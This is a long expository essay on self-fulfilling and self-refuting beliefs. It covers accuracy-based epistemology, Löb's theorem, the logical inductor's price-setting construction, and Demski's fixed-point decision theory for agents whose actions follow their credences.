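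They also have a more ordinary reason for counting this way. Suppose Ankita forecasts a single storm next week, with a 75 percent chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25 percent chance of Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Ankita's total error is 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, although only Ankita predicted a storm.

The method works against bribes that require certainty of a falsehood, but Joyce and Weatherson admit that it fails against some others. Suppose Ankita's credences in two unrelated claims are 0.9 and 0.5, and these match the chances. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the other claim will become certain to be true, and she can raise her credence in it to 1. Her expected error on the two claims then falls from 0.34 to 0.0901. Counting her credences in combinations of the two claims doesn't remove the advantage. Joyce's earlier condition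 rules out this bribe as not ratifiable, because once she has taken it, returning to 0.9 would be more accurate.

### Self-fulfilling credences in ordinary life

Neither of Joyce's remedies helps when a more accurate credence is also ratifiable. Marxen's main example is a student, Sony, who has to do some unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. He will do it unless he becomes too pessimistic about the course, in which case he will skip it and do badly. In the past, he has avoided this pessimism half the time. It seems rational for him to have a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly.

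That credence has an expected error of 0.25. If Sony became certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly skip the preparation and be right, so his expected error would be close to 0. On the causal theory he ought to be almost certain of failure. This pessimism is ratifiable because it is accurate on the supposition that he has adopted it. He is also not trading one error for several truths. Counting more claims makes things worse, since he would also be right to expect low grades and disappointed parents.

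A credence of 0.5 and certainty of failure can both be fixed points for Sony, provided that a credence of 0.5 now leaves open whether he will become pessimistic later. The accuracy rule selects certainty of failure. Konek and Levinstein's standard would let him stay at 0.5, which is an advantage over the causal theory, but it would also let him jump to certainty of failure. Anyone who thinks that his record makes 0.5 the only rational credence needs a standard that does more than exclude credences that don't match the chance.

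Richard Pettigrew has defended the causal theory by explaining away people's reactions to Imps. He argues that in ordinary life, credences that fit the evidence also maximize expected accuracy, so people use fit with the evidence as a shortcut. The shortcut gives the wrong answer only in bizarre cases such as Imps, which involves mind-reading children.

Marxen replies that cases like Sony's are common. A basketball player has a 30 percent chance of making a shot, but if she becomes sure that she will miss, she changes her technique and misses. A man probably won't go to a particular restaurant, but if he were sure that he was going, he would order ahead and then go. A third example shows especially clearly that the problem isn't the practical harm a belief might do. A person thinks a loud noise is unlikely, but if he were certain that one was coming, he would shout across the room to warn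 his partner, and the shout would be a loud noise. Being certain would do him no harm, but it would be strange given his evidence.

The examples are persuasive against a rule that *requires* certainty. They show less clearly what it would be rational to believe after the change, because a person already drawing breath to shout has good evidence that there will be a loud noise.

Marxen traces the problem to the idea that rational belief is a means to accuracy. If it were, Marxen adds, the accuracy of a person's future beliefs should count as well as that of her present ones. She might then have to accept less accurate beliefs today in exchange for more accurate ones next year. Joyce and Weatherson reject such exchanges, holding that people should have credences that are accurate now, not credences that cause accuracy later. But that distinction is hard to apply to Bob at the edge of the chasm,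 because his credence can only prove accurate when he jumps.

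## A program that predicts its own probabilities

Bob and Emily had unlimited time to think, so once they knew how their credences would affect the facts, they could work out every consequence immediately. A program takes time to calculate, and until it finishes, it needs some probability for the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them day by day. Some of those claims are about the program's own probabilities.

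They illustrate the most awkward of these claims with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks a woman how likely it is that, at ten the next morning, she will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. The reaction function is

f(c) = 1 if c < 0.8, and f(c) = 0 if c ≥ 0.8.

This is a self-refuting case, like Ruth's promotion but with a higher threshold.

The standard Bayesian account cannot describe a program that predicts its own probabilities. The program's probability for a claim on a given day is the result of a calculation, so it is a mathematical fact, and the laws of probability require certainty about every mathematical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. It could therefore never learn anything about its own probabilities by thinking for longer.

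### Claims that a proof would make true

Logicians had already studied self-fulfilling claims with proof in place of probability. A system that proves claims about whole numbers from a list of axioms can also prove claims about what it can prove, because numbers can encode proofs. Suppose that, for some claim p, the system can prove "if I can prove p, then p". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system can then prove p itself, a result known as *Löb's theorem*.

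The argument uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if I can prove S, then p". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

1. Suppose the system can prove S. It can then prove the equivalent sentence, "if I can prove S, then p".
2. A system that has a proof of S can check it, so it can also prove "I can prove S".
3. Together these give p. So if the system can prove S, it can prove p. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if I can prove S, then I can prove p".
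4. By assumption, it can prove "if I can prove p, then p". It therefore proves "if I can prove S, then p".
5. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S. By checking the proof, it also proves "I can prove S".
6. From steps 4 and 5, it proves p.

A reasoner of this kind therefore has no selection problem. If a climber believes only what he can prove, and he can prove the statement "If I can prove that I will land, then I will land", he has to conclude that he will land. James's climber could also have expected to fall and been right.

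Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the theorem to programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One program looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, it will defect only if it first proves that it will defect. For large enough k, both copies find the proof and defect, although one might expect the search to find nothing and both to cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch published in 2019. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with its copy. The designer therefore selects the outcome by choosing which claim a proof would make true.

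Löb's theorem also limits how far a system can trust itself. If a system could prove "if I can prove p, then p" for every p, including 0 = 1, then by the theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. For this reason, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, used high probability instead of proof when they looked for a reasoner that trusts itself.

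Self-refuting claims are less of a problem for a system that only proves things. Gödel's example amounts to "This system cannot prove this sentence". A consistent system leaves that sentence unproved, which makes it true. The woman with the scanner cannot avoid the problem this way, because she has to have some credence in her friend's claim.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and three colleagues asked how much a system that assigns probabilities to sentences could know about those probabilities. It cannot know them exactly, for the reason that Caie found in Ruth's case. They proposed a slightly weaker requirement, the *probabilistic reflection principle*. Let P(A) be the system's probability for a sentence A. For any numbers a and b,

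if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain that its probability lies in any range that contains it, however narrow, as long as the probability is not exactly at the edge.

Let A be the claim "P(A) < 0.8". If P(A) were 0.5, the system would be certain that P(A) was between 0 and 0.8. It would then be certain of A, so P(A) would have to be 1. If P(A) were 0.9, the system would be certain that P(A) was above 0.8, so P(A) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.8. When P(A) is 0.8, the system is certain that P(A) is between 0.799 and 0.801, and certain of every narrower range around 0.8. But it is also 80 percent confident that P(A) is below 0.8, which is false.

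Caie's argument assumed that Ruth could always tell which side of the threshold her credence was on. The reflection principle drops that assumption only when the probability is exactly at the threshold, which is enough to avoid the contradiction. The number 0.8 is still not a fixed point, because f(0.8) = 0. The system can have this probability only because it cannot tell exactly what the probability is.

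Christiano and his colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle and obeys the laws of probability. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is related to Brouwer's. The proof shows that an acceptable state exists, but it doesn't describe how an agent could reach that state or how the agent's beliefs would change over time. No program could compute the whole assignment, because the assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0.

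### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' program, a *logical inductor*, does have a history. It treats its probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so when the probability is 0.7, traders can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The traders are small programs that the inductor simulates. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

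The inductor must set prices that no efficient trader can *exploit*. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each way of assigning true or false to the sentences gives the trader's holdings a possible value, unless the prover has already ruled that assignment out. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings over time never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit.

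Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the prover proves the sentence. After that, the trader makes 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true but will never settle which, and their shares sell for 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, so a trader can repeat this purchase and gain without limit. Traders therefore force the inductor's prices to reflect connections between sentences, even when nobody can decide the sentences themselves.

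In the familiar betting arguments for the laws of probability, an agent must never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Only an agent who knows all of logic could meet that standard, since a bookmaker who knows a theorem the agent doesn't can always profit. The new criterion forbids losses only to traders that work within the time limit and can keep winning.

### Setting prices that depend on the trades

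The inductor has to set prices that take the trades into account, but the trades depend on the prices. For example, a trader in shares of the 80 percent claim might buy one share if the price is below 80 cents and sell one otherwise. It would trade at every price and always be right, so no price would protect the inductor from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to be a continuous function of the prices. A permitted trader might buy one share at 79 cents or less, sell one at 81 cents or more, and change its order smoothly in between, placing no order at 80 cents. In effect, traders have access to prices only to a limited precision.

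The inductor then sets the prices for day n as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader. It gives them budgets and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list.
2. For any set of prices, it can calculate what the combined trader would buy and sell. Let T(p) be the number of shares in some sentence that the trader would buy when prices are p, with sales counted as negative.
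3. Consider a rule that changes each price p to p + T(p), kept between 0 and 1. It raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell.
4. Since T is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot make money whatever turns out to be true.
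5. The inductor goes through possible sets of prices one by one until it finds a set at which the combined trader can gain at most $2⁻ⁿ that day.

The combined trader's gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1, so it can't exploit the market. No single efficient trader can either, because the combined trader always includes a fixed fraction of each one's orders and would exploit the market if any of them could.

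These prices are a fixed point of the rule in step 3, not of the reaction function f. The inductor can therefore set a price for a self-refuting claim even though f has no fixed point. It searches until it finds such prices before it outputs any, so it doesn't need repeated correction, which would go back and forth forever on such a claim.

### Why the price approaches 80 percent

The theorem about the scanner claim covers a series of claims, one for each day. The claim for day n is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices approach 80 cents as n grows. With any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1, the prices approach that threshold instead.

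Suppose the price fell to 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. The claims for those days would be true, so a trader that bought then would gain at least 25 cents a share. It could limit its risk by waiting for the prover to confirm each claim before buying again. Over time it would exploit the market, which the inductor's design rules out. If the price rose to 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, the claims for those days would be false, and a trader that sold shares would gain at least 85 cents on each. The same argument works for any distance from 80 cents, however small.

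Traders can exploit a price that stays a fixed distance from the threshold, even though their strategies must be continuous, because they can make those strategies steeper over time. On day n, a trader can go from buying nothing to buying a full share over a price range of 1/n. The prices that such traders can't exploit therefore lie in an ever narrower band around 80 cents.

Within that band, the claim is true on days when the price is slightly below 80 cents and false on the others. If an efficient trader could tell that the claim was true on more than 80 percent of days, it would profit from buying, and if on fewer, from selling. No such trader can therefore distinguish the outcomes from tosses of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The proportion of true claims keeps returning to about 80 percent, and if it settles, it settles there.

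The inductor calculates its prices without any real randomness, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the calculation and know the outcome. Perdomo's forecaster also relied on errors canceling out, but it needed a random choice, which doesn't help someone who knows her own credence exactly. The inductor needs no random choice because it cannot compute in time which side of 80 cents its price is on.

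Someone who could see the exact price would still make money from the inductor every day. A buyer would gain about 20 cents when the price was just below the threshold, and a seller would gain about 80 cents when it was at or just above it. The inductor is exposed to the same kind of loss as Ruth when she bets on her promotion, but no efficient trader can exploit this.

The inductor also doesn't choose the most accurate probability available. If 80 percent of the claims are true and the price is always about 0.8, the average squared error is

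0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The inductor would make every claim true and reduce the error to about 0.04 if it always stayed just below the threshold. Greaves's decision-theoretic rule would favor this. The market prevents it, because a trader could then buy every day for 80 cents and always receive $1. Under both the market and Konek and Levinstein's standard, a probability is evaluated by how well it fits the facts, with no credit for making the facts easier to predict.

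### What the inductor learns about itself

The *introspection* theorem covers any series of claims of the form "my probability for this sentence today is between a and b", as long as a program can generate the series efficiently. The inductor becomes nearly certain that a claim is true if the probability is inside the range by a small margin, and nearly certain that it is false if the probability is outside by that margin. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink toward zero over time. This is close to the 2013 reflection principle, but here an actual program approaches it step by step. As before, the theorem guarantees nothing about a probability at the very edge of the range, which is where the 80 percent claim ends up.

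The inductor also learns to match its current probabilities to the ones it expects to have later. This is a version of Reflection, but it is weaker than trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and expects to learn the truth later, but then to become certain of the claim if it is false and of its negation if it is true. Its expected later probability is 0.5, the same as its current one, so it satisfies the condition even though it has no confidence in its future judgment.

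A further theorem, *self-trust*, rules this out. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 0.95, its probability for the claim on that supposition is at least 0.95. An exact version would be wrong for self-refuting claims. One example is a claim that is true if and only if its later probability is below 0.5. If the inductor supposes that this probability will be exactly 0.5, the claim is false on that supposition, so it should give the claim a probability near 0. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it should give the claim a probability of about 0.5. The theorem therefore uses a blurred condition, which counts a later probability gradually more as it rises past the threshold.

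The inductor's self-trust survives self-influence, even though self-influence broke Reflection for the woman at the stream. We could give the inductor a series of claims like hers, in which unpredictable digits of pi stand in for luck and each claim's chance is 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is its price. By the same reasoning about traders, the price should approach the fixed point, 0.4. The inductor would then come to give almost no probability to a later price far from 0.4, such as 0.9. The self-trust theorem weights each supposition by its probability, so it requires almost nothing of the inductor's beliefs on the supposition that the later price is 0.9. The inductor satisfies Reflection in the only way the woman could, by expecting to be at a fixed point.

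Löb's theorem also has a counterpart here. Suppose the prover works from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows from day to day, the inductor's probability that no proof within the limit leads to a contradiction approaches 1. But its probability that the axioms are consistent without any limit, which the axioms themselves cannot prove, approaches neither 0 nor 1.

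### What the theorems leave open

All of these results hold only eventually. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the inductor stays within it, but the theorems do not specify that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program could calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its price takes to get close to $1 and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor.

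The woman with the scanner has to answer one question about ten o'clock tomorrow, but the theorem about paradoxical claims applies only to a long series of such questions, once the inductor has learned the pattern. The method is also far too slow for practical use, because it searches through sets of prices by brute force and simulates a growing list of traders.

Logical induction also doesn't clearly explain how beliefs change from one day to the next. The inductor can conditionalize on a new axiom, and the resulting prices meet the criterion for the enlarged set of axioms. But its beliefs normally change because the balance among thousands of traders has shifted. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that this mechanism is not very transparent, and leave open whether the individual steps have a more principled description.

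The criterion also leaves the selection problem unsolved. Consider a series of claims, each of which is true if and only if its own price that day is above 50 cents. Prices close to $1 make the claims true and prices close to zero make them false, but nobody can make much by trading in either case, so the criterion permits both patterns. In the construction, the inductor uses the first good enough set of prices that its search finds, so the result can depend on the order in which it lists the possibilities.

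Experience would not correct an unfortunate choice. If the prices stayed near zero, every claim would turn out false, and a trader who bought shares hoping the price would rise would lose money. The inductor would be like the climber who expects to fall. Löb's theorem would force a system that relied on proof to accept a claim that its own proof would make true, but the market has no equivalent. The order of a search is a poor reason to prefer one outcome to another, especially if a decision rule then uses the prices.

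## A robot whose motors obey its beliefs

Under *fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, an agent with several fixed points adopts the one it expects to be best for it, rather than whichever one a search finds first. The AI researcher Abram Demski described the theory in an informal essay, *FixDT* (2023), and credited the ideas first to Scott Garrabrant, lead author on *Logical Induction*, and then to Sam Eisenstat and others.

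Demski starts from stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it. A sensible rule for such a world is to believe in the magic if you want it to work, and otherwise not to. An agent that starts with ordinary probabilities can't follow this rule, because its starting probability already determines whether the magic works.

### Choosing the best fixed point

Demski therefore uses "belief" to mean a map, b, rather than a probability. For any probability distribution p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is the distribution that would then be accurate. This extends the reaction function from one credence to all of the agent's credences. But b is only the agent's view of how the world reacts, so it can be mistaken. If the agent thinks that its beliefs affect nothing, b(p) is the same for every p.

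The agent must then satisfy two constraints:

- Epistemic: it must adopt a fixed point, a distribution p for which b(p) = p.
- Instrumental: among the fixed points, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent.

Robert should therefore expect to recover and the Alpine climber should be certain of landing, as under Antill's rule for self-fulfilling beliefs. It makes no difference whether the climber asks about landing or falling. The woman at the stream still has to adopt 0.4, her only fixed point.

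One might ask why the woman shouldn't ignore the epistemic constraint and be certain of success, since that would raise her chance to 0.7. An earlier account of Garrabrant's idea has an answer. If she adopts certainty because it leads to a chance of 0.7, then 0.7 is what she really expects, and a person who really expects 0.7 has a chance of only 0.55. Her plan relies on a confidence that she doesn't have. (A pill that made her confident would get around this, because her confidence would no longer depend on her reasoning.)

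Demski requires b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. This excludes the accurate map for a self-refuting claim such as "my credence in this claim is below 1/2", because that map jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2. The agent can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, and it ends up with a credence of about 1/2. Demski defends the requirement by saying that b describes how the agent forms its beliefs, and that continuity reflects the limits of the agent's self-knowledge. So FixDT handles self-refuting cases much as the logical inductor does, by assuming the agent can't see its own credences exactly.

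### Combining partial knowledge

An agent that is unsure how the world reacts can combine several maps in a weighted sum:

b(p) = w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p),

where the weights add up to 1. If neither map depends on p, this is the ordinary average of two forecasts. But a map can also express a single piece of information and leave everything else open. Suppose b₁ contains only the information that a motor has a 1/5 chance of running. It changes the probability of running to 1/5 and otherwise alters p as little as possible. Suppose b₂ contains only the information that a wheel turns exactly when the motor runs, so it removes all probability from cases in which one moves without the other.

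The only distribution that both maps leave unchanged is the one in which the motor has a 1/5 chance of running and the wheel turns exactly when the motor runs. This distribution fits both pieces of information, and it is therefore a fixed point of the weighted sum whatever the weights are. Demski writes that the sum has no other fixed point, which is true as long as the agent is unsure whether the wheel will turn. If the agent is certain that the wheel won't turn, neither map can change that, and the sum has another fixed point, in which the motor has a w₁/5 chance of running and the wheel never turns.

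Observation fits the same format. A map can take the state of the world as input and output what is observed. If such a map has overwhelming weight, its effect is roughly the same as conditionalization. Demski left the details for later work.

### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

An agent that has chosen its probabilities would normally still have to decide what to do. Demski removes this second decision by wiring a robot's motor to the robot's credence that the motor will run. The motor might run with a chance equal to the credence, or whenever the credence is above 3/4. As long as the motor runs at one fixed point and not at another, the robot decides whether to run it by choosing between them. If the robot needs charging and the motor would take it to its charger, the best fixed point is certainty that the motor will run.

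FixDT therefore doesn't need a list of possible actions. An action is whatever happens in a part of the world that responds to the agent's credences. Demski sees no difference in kind between his fingers, which type what he expects them to type, and a general's troops, who go where the general expects them to go. Velleman also identified intentions with expectations that make themselves true, but he had to explain what moves a person to do what she expects. The robot does what it expects because its beliefs are wired to its motors.

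The things that respond to a robot's beliefs can include other agents. If one robot believes that another's chance of cooperating rises with its own, it can choose a fixed point at which both probably cooperate. Löb's theorem guaranteed a version of this cooperation for programs that search for proofs. Demski admits that no comparable result shows that two FixDT robots would come to have the beliefs they need.

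### What the robot cannot observe

A designer could write the wiring into b, but that would amount to giving the robot a list of actions again. The robot should learn for itself which things respond to its credences. That is, its map b should come to have the same fixed points as the *true map*, which gives the actual chances for any credences the robot might adopt.

Demski compares the true map to a correction for overconfidence. If the events that a forecaster calls 90 percent likely happen only 80 percent of the time, she should normally lower those forecasts to 80 percent. But if the events react to her forecasts, lowering them might reduce the events' frequency to 70 percent or raise it to 100 percent.

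The robot can't plot the true map by trying out every credence and reading off the resulting chance. It sees only whether the motor ran, not the chance that it would, and the epistemic constraint lets it adopt only fixed points of its current map. It has to learn by changing the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose its credence that the motor will run is 1/2, and under one hypothesis this credence gives the motor a 1/3 chance of running. If the motor then fails to run, that hypothesis gains weight.

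Demski's main example shows how this can fail. The true map has a good fixed point and a bad one, and the robot's only other hypothesis moves every distribution halfway to the bad one. To put numbers on it, let the true map t be the climber's function, where c is now the robot's credence that the motor will run. The good fixed point is 1 and the bad one is 0, so the false hypothesis maps c to c/2. If the robot gives the two hypotheses equal weight, then

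b(c) = 0.5t(c) + 0.25c.

This is lower than c for every credence above 0. For example, it is 0.375 when c is 0.5, and 0.75 when c is 1. The only fixed point is 0, so the robot becomes certain that the motor won't run, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, so neither gains weight, and the same thing happens every day after that. The robot therefore never learns which hypothesis is true, even though it gave the true one half the weight from the start.

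The robot would have learned if it had started with more confidence in the true map. With a weight of 0.9 on the true map, b has a fixed point at about 0.95. There the motor is certain to run, while the false hypothesis gives it a chance of only about 0.47. Each run therefore increases the weight of the true map and brings the fixed point closer to 1. In this example the starting weight of the true map must be at least 0.6, because with any less the robot's only fixed point is 0.

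Economists have studied similar traps. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines a *steady state* as a belief paired with an action that is best given that belief and whose result leaves the belief unchanged. Demski compares the trap to one in *futarchy*, a proposal to make decisions by betting markets. A trader can block an option by betting heavily that it would turn out badly. Nobody then tries the option, so the trader gets the money back and the prediction is never tested. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's decision markets may be the best remedy, but has no proposal for combining them with FixDT.

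Simplicity might help a learner choose between explanations when experience can't. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) considers a learner with two explanations that predict the same results if she changes course and different results if she persists. In earlier theories, she could settle on an action if any explanation that fitted her experience justified it. In the paper's theory, the simplest of those explanations must justify it. But this would help the robot only if the true map happened to be simpler than its rival.

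### Why attracting points are easier to learn

Demski is more hopeful about attracting fixed points. With the climber's function, 0 and 1 are attracting and 0.5 is repelling. If the robot's credence is 0.7, the motor runs 90 percent of the time, so hypotheses that would raise the credence gain weight, and the credence moves toward 1. If its credence is 0.52, the motor runs 54 percent of the time, so a hypothesis that would bring the credence back to 0.5 tends to lose weight, even though 0.5 is a fixed point.

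An attracting fixed point helps only if the robot's credence gets close enough to it. With these numbers, the good fixed point in Demski's example is attracting, but the robot with equal weights still never learns it. A robot that learns only attracting points may also learn a terrible one and miss the one it most wants because that one is repelling. If the motor copies the robot's credence, every credence is a fixed point but none is attracting, which also makes learning difficult.

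Economists face the same question when an economy has several possible equilibria, each of which would come about if everyone expected it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) explains that an equilibrium is *learnable* if people who estimate their forecasts from past data converge to it, and that learnability can be used to select among equilibria. In *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022), a model with multiple equilibria has at most one that people could reach by such learning. Learnability solves the selection problem there, but the equilibrium people can reach may not be the one they would prefer.

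### Trying to control one of two switches

Demski's essay doesn't set out a version of FixDT for an agent that acts repeatedly. One commenter sketched one. An agent observes two systems, A and B, which each take one of two positions at every step. It controls one of them, and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If x is the agent's credence that the system it controls will take a given position, the chance of that position is

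f(x) = ½ + ½∛(2x − 1).

This function has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at ½. A credence of 0.6, for example, produces a chance of about 0.79.

Suppose the agent wants both systems to be up, and at first gives equal weight to controlling A and controlling B. Its credence that A will be up then has to satisfy

x = ½f(x) + ½ · ½.

The highest solution is about 0.68 for both A and B. If the agent controls A, A will be up about 85 percent of the time, while B will be up half the time. From this record, the agent learns that A is the system it controls. As the weight of that hypothesis approaches 1, the credence the agent can adopt for A also approaches 1, which lets it control A, and its credence for B returns to ½.

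The commenter pointed out that this fails if the fixed points at 0 and 1 are repelling, as with f(x) = ½ + ½(2x − 1)³. If the agent has any doubt about which system it controls, its only fixed point is then ½, so it has nothing to choose between. The commenter didn't see why it would be so bad if an agent could learn only attracting points.

The sketch supports Demski's conjecture but does not prove it in general. It works because the two hypotheses predict different results at a credence the agent can adopt. In Demski's example, they predict the same result at the only credence the agent can adopt.

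Another commenter doubted that such failures matter. If doing a handstand under the full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would create utopia, the commenter argued, nobody would ever discover that either, because nobody would try it. Demski accepted the comparison, provided that nobody would ever try the handstand, but pointed out that the robot can't confirm a fixed point it doesn't already believe in unless it violates the epistemic constraint.

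The commenter then proposed a way to find repelling points. If the robot's map moves credences outward everywhere along the boundary of some region, the map must have a fixed point inside. The robot can adopt that point and see what happens. If the true map has no fixed point there, the results will change the robot's map, which will then have a new fixed point inside the region for the robot to try.

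Demski replied that a trader in a logical inductor makes no reliable profit by holding the market at a repelling point. The trader's wealth rises and falls like a gambler's in a fair game, and eventually it goes broke. The commenter answered that if the robot adopts a true fixed point, any hypothesis that denies that the point is fixed will predict the wrong chance and lose weight. They did not resolve the disagreement, and neither offered a full proof.

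The commenter's last point is correct for the robot in Demski's example. If the robot could hold a credence of 1, the false hypothesis would give the motor only a 1/2 chance of running, so ten runs in a row would multiply the odds in favor of the truth by 1,024. But the robot's own map rules out that credence. A robot that occasionally broke the epistemic constraint could discover its mistake, as a bank can discover a better model by using it for a while, but it would sometimes hold credences that, as far as it could tell, were wrong.

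Even a robot that knew the true map might be unable to find the map's fixed points. If the world reacts only weakly to the agent's credences, there is exactly one fixed point, so FixDT offers a choice only when reactions are strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a stable model when reactions are strong is *PPAD-hard*, which means that it is at least as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This hardness applies to any method, not just retraining. FixDT is more demanding, because the agent has to find the best fixed point, not just any one.

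Learning algorithms can do better if they can mix several models at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that common algorithms reach mixtures that are stable on average. The robot can't easily use this result, because it needs to settle on one set of credences, and a mixture can be stable on average even when none of the models in it is stable.

### Building in optimism

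Demski also considered borrowing from *active inference*, a theory of the brain and behavior developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. *Active inference* (2019) explains that the theory replaces the rewards of ordinary machine learning with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), the agent supposes that it has achieved its goals and works out which actions it most probably took. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) adds that such an agent's behavior gives it evidence for its beliefs about what it does. In FixDT, movements also follow from expectations, but the agent has no built-in bias toward expecting success.

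The first repair puts the bias in the motor, which shifts the robot's credence toward the better outcome and acts on the result, instead of copying the credence directly. Suppose running is better, and the motor runs with a chance of 0.2 + 0.8c, where c is the robot's credence that it will run. The only fixed point is now 1, and it is attracting. A robot that starts at 0.3 finds that the motor runs 44 percent of the time, raises its credence to match, and continues upward toward certainty. The robot can no longer learn to keep the motor off, but it has no reason to, since running is better.

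Demski objects that the motor now has to distinguish better outcomes from worse ones. The more good outcomes it is supposed to make learnable, the more intelligent it has to be. One might as well let the motor make the best decision based on the robot's beliefs, which is a return to ordinary decision theory.

The second repair puts the bias into the credences. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs, knowing that its forecasts can cause or prevent them. It reports honestly, and when several forecasts would be accurate, it publishes the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5 percent more runs than it forecast. If it forecasts 20, there are 21. If it then raises its forecast to 21, there are about 22. A forecast of zero would be accurate, but zero is a repelling fixed point, which means that honest corrections move any nonzero forecast further away from it.

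The network's executives therefore tell reporters to publish 10 percent less than their honest forecast. After a week with 20 runs, they publish a forecast of 18, and there are 18.9. The next forecast is 17, and the number of runs keeps falling. Demski objects that the published figures are no longer probabilities in any useful sense, because the network has stopped trying to make them accurate. Demski also objects that viewers may notice the bias and add the 10 percent back, in which case the number of runs starts to rise again.

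Whether the bias works therefore depends on whether the world reacts to the published figure or to the one people think the network really believes. Demski thinks the method will work in some cases and fail in many others. The world might also react to the agent's map b instead of its probabilities. The agent would then need a map of how the world reacts to maps, and Demski leaves open how to stop this regress.

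Biased credences can also be a poor guide to action. Suppose a runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, so her credence that she will win is 0.12. To make winning her goal, she raises her credence in winning to 0.28 and adjusts her other credences to fit, which raises her credence that she will train to 0.75. This is an improvement, but she has no reason to stop at 0.75 when she would do best to train for certain. If she instead sets her credence in winning at 0.5, she has to distort her other beliefs too, because even certain training would only justify a credence of 0.36.

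A proposal from June 2026 is meant to avoid both problems by treating a goal as a slight upward pressure on a credence instead of a fixed value. Evidence holds most of the runner's credences in place, including her chance of winning if she trains. Her credence that she will train is free to move, because it will be accurate whatever its value. Even a very slight pressure can therefore raise it to 1 while hardly affecting her other credences. The runner also doesn't have to find and compare every fixed point, which FixDT would require.

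But this proposal has no precise formal version yet, and it lacks one advantage of FixDT. A climber who begins by expecting to fall is at an attracting fixed point, and a slight pressure won't raise his credence in landing past 0.5. FixDT would let him go straight to certainty of landing, if he knew that this was a fixed point.

### Models that confirm themselves

FixDT relies on continuity to guarantee a fixed point. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019), in *Causality and deceit*, reach a similar result by self-reference, as Löb did. They study *causal models*, which describe how causes produce effects, and allow a process to depend on which model of it people accept. Their examples include placebos and the early days of Facebook, which could attract members only by convincing them that their friends had already joined. They make three assumptions:

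- Every model describes exactly one process.
- Every process has a model, at least up to differences that nobody can observe.
- If someone controls a process by setting one of its inputs, setting the same input in the model gives a model of the controlled process.

From these they prove that every process that depends on its own model has a *self-confirming* model, one whose predictions come true when people accept it. The construction takes three steps:

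1. For any model m, let S(m) be the model that predicts what m would predict if it received itself as an input.
2. Consider what the process would do if people accepted S(m). This is itself a process with m as an input, so by the second assumption it has a model, G.
3. Let people accept S(G). By step 1, S(G) predicts what G predicts when it receives G as an input. By step 2, that is what the process does if people accept S(G). So the prediction is correct.

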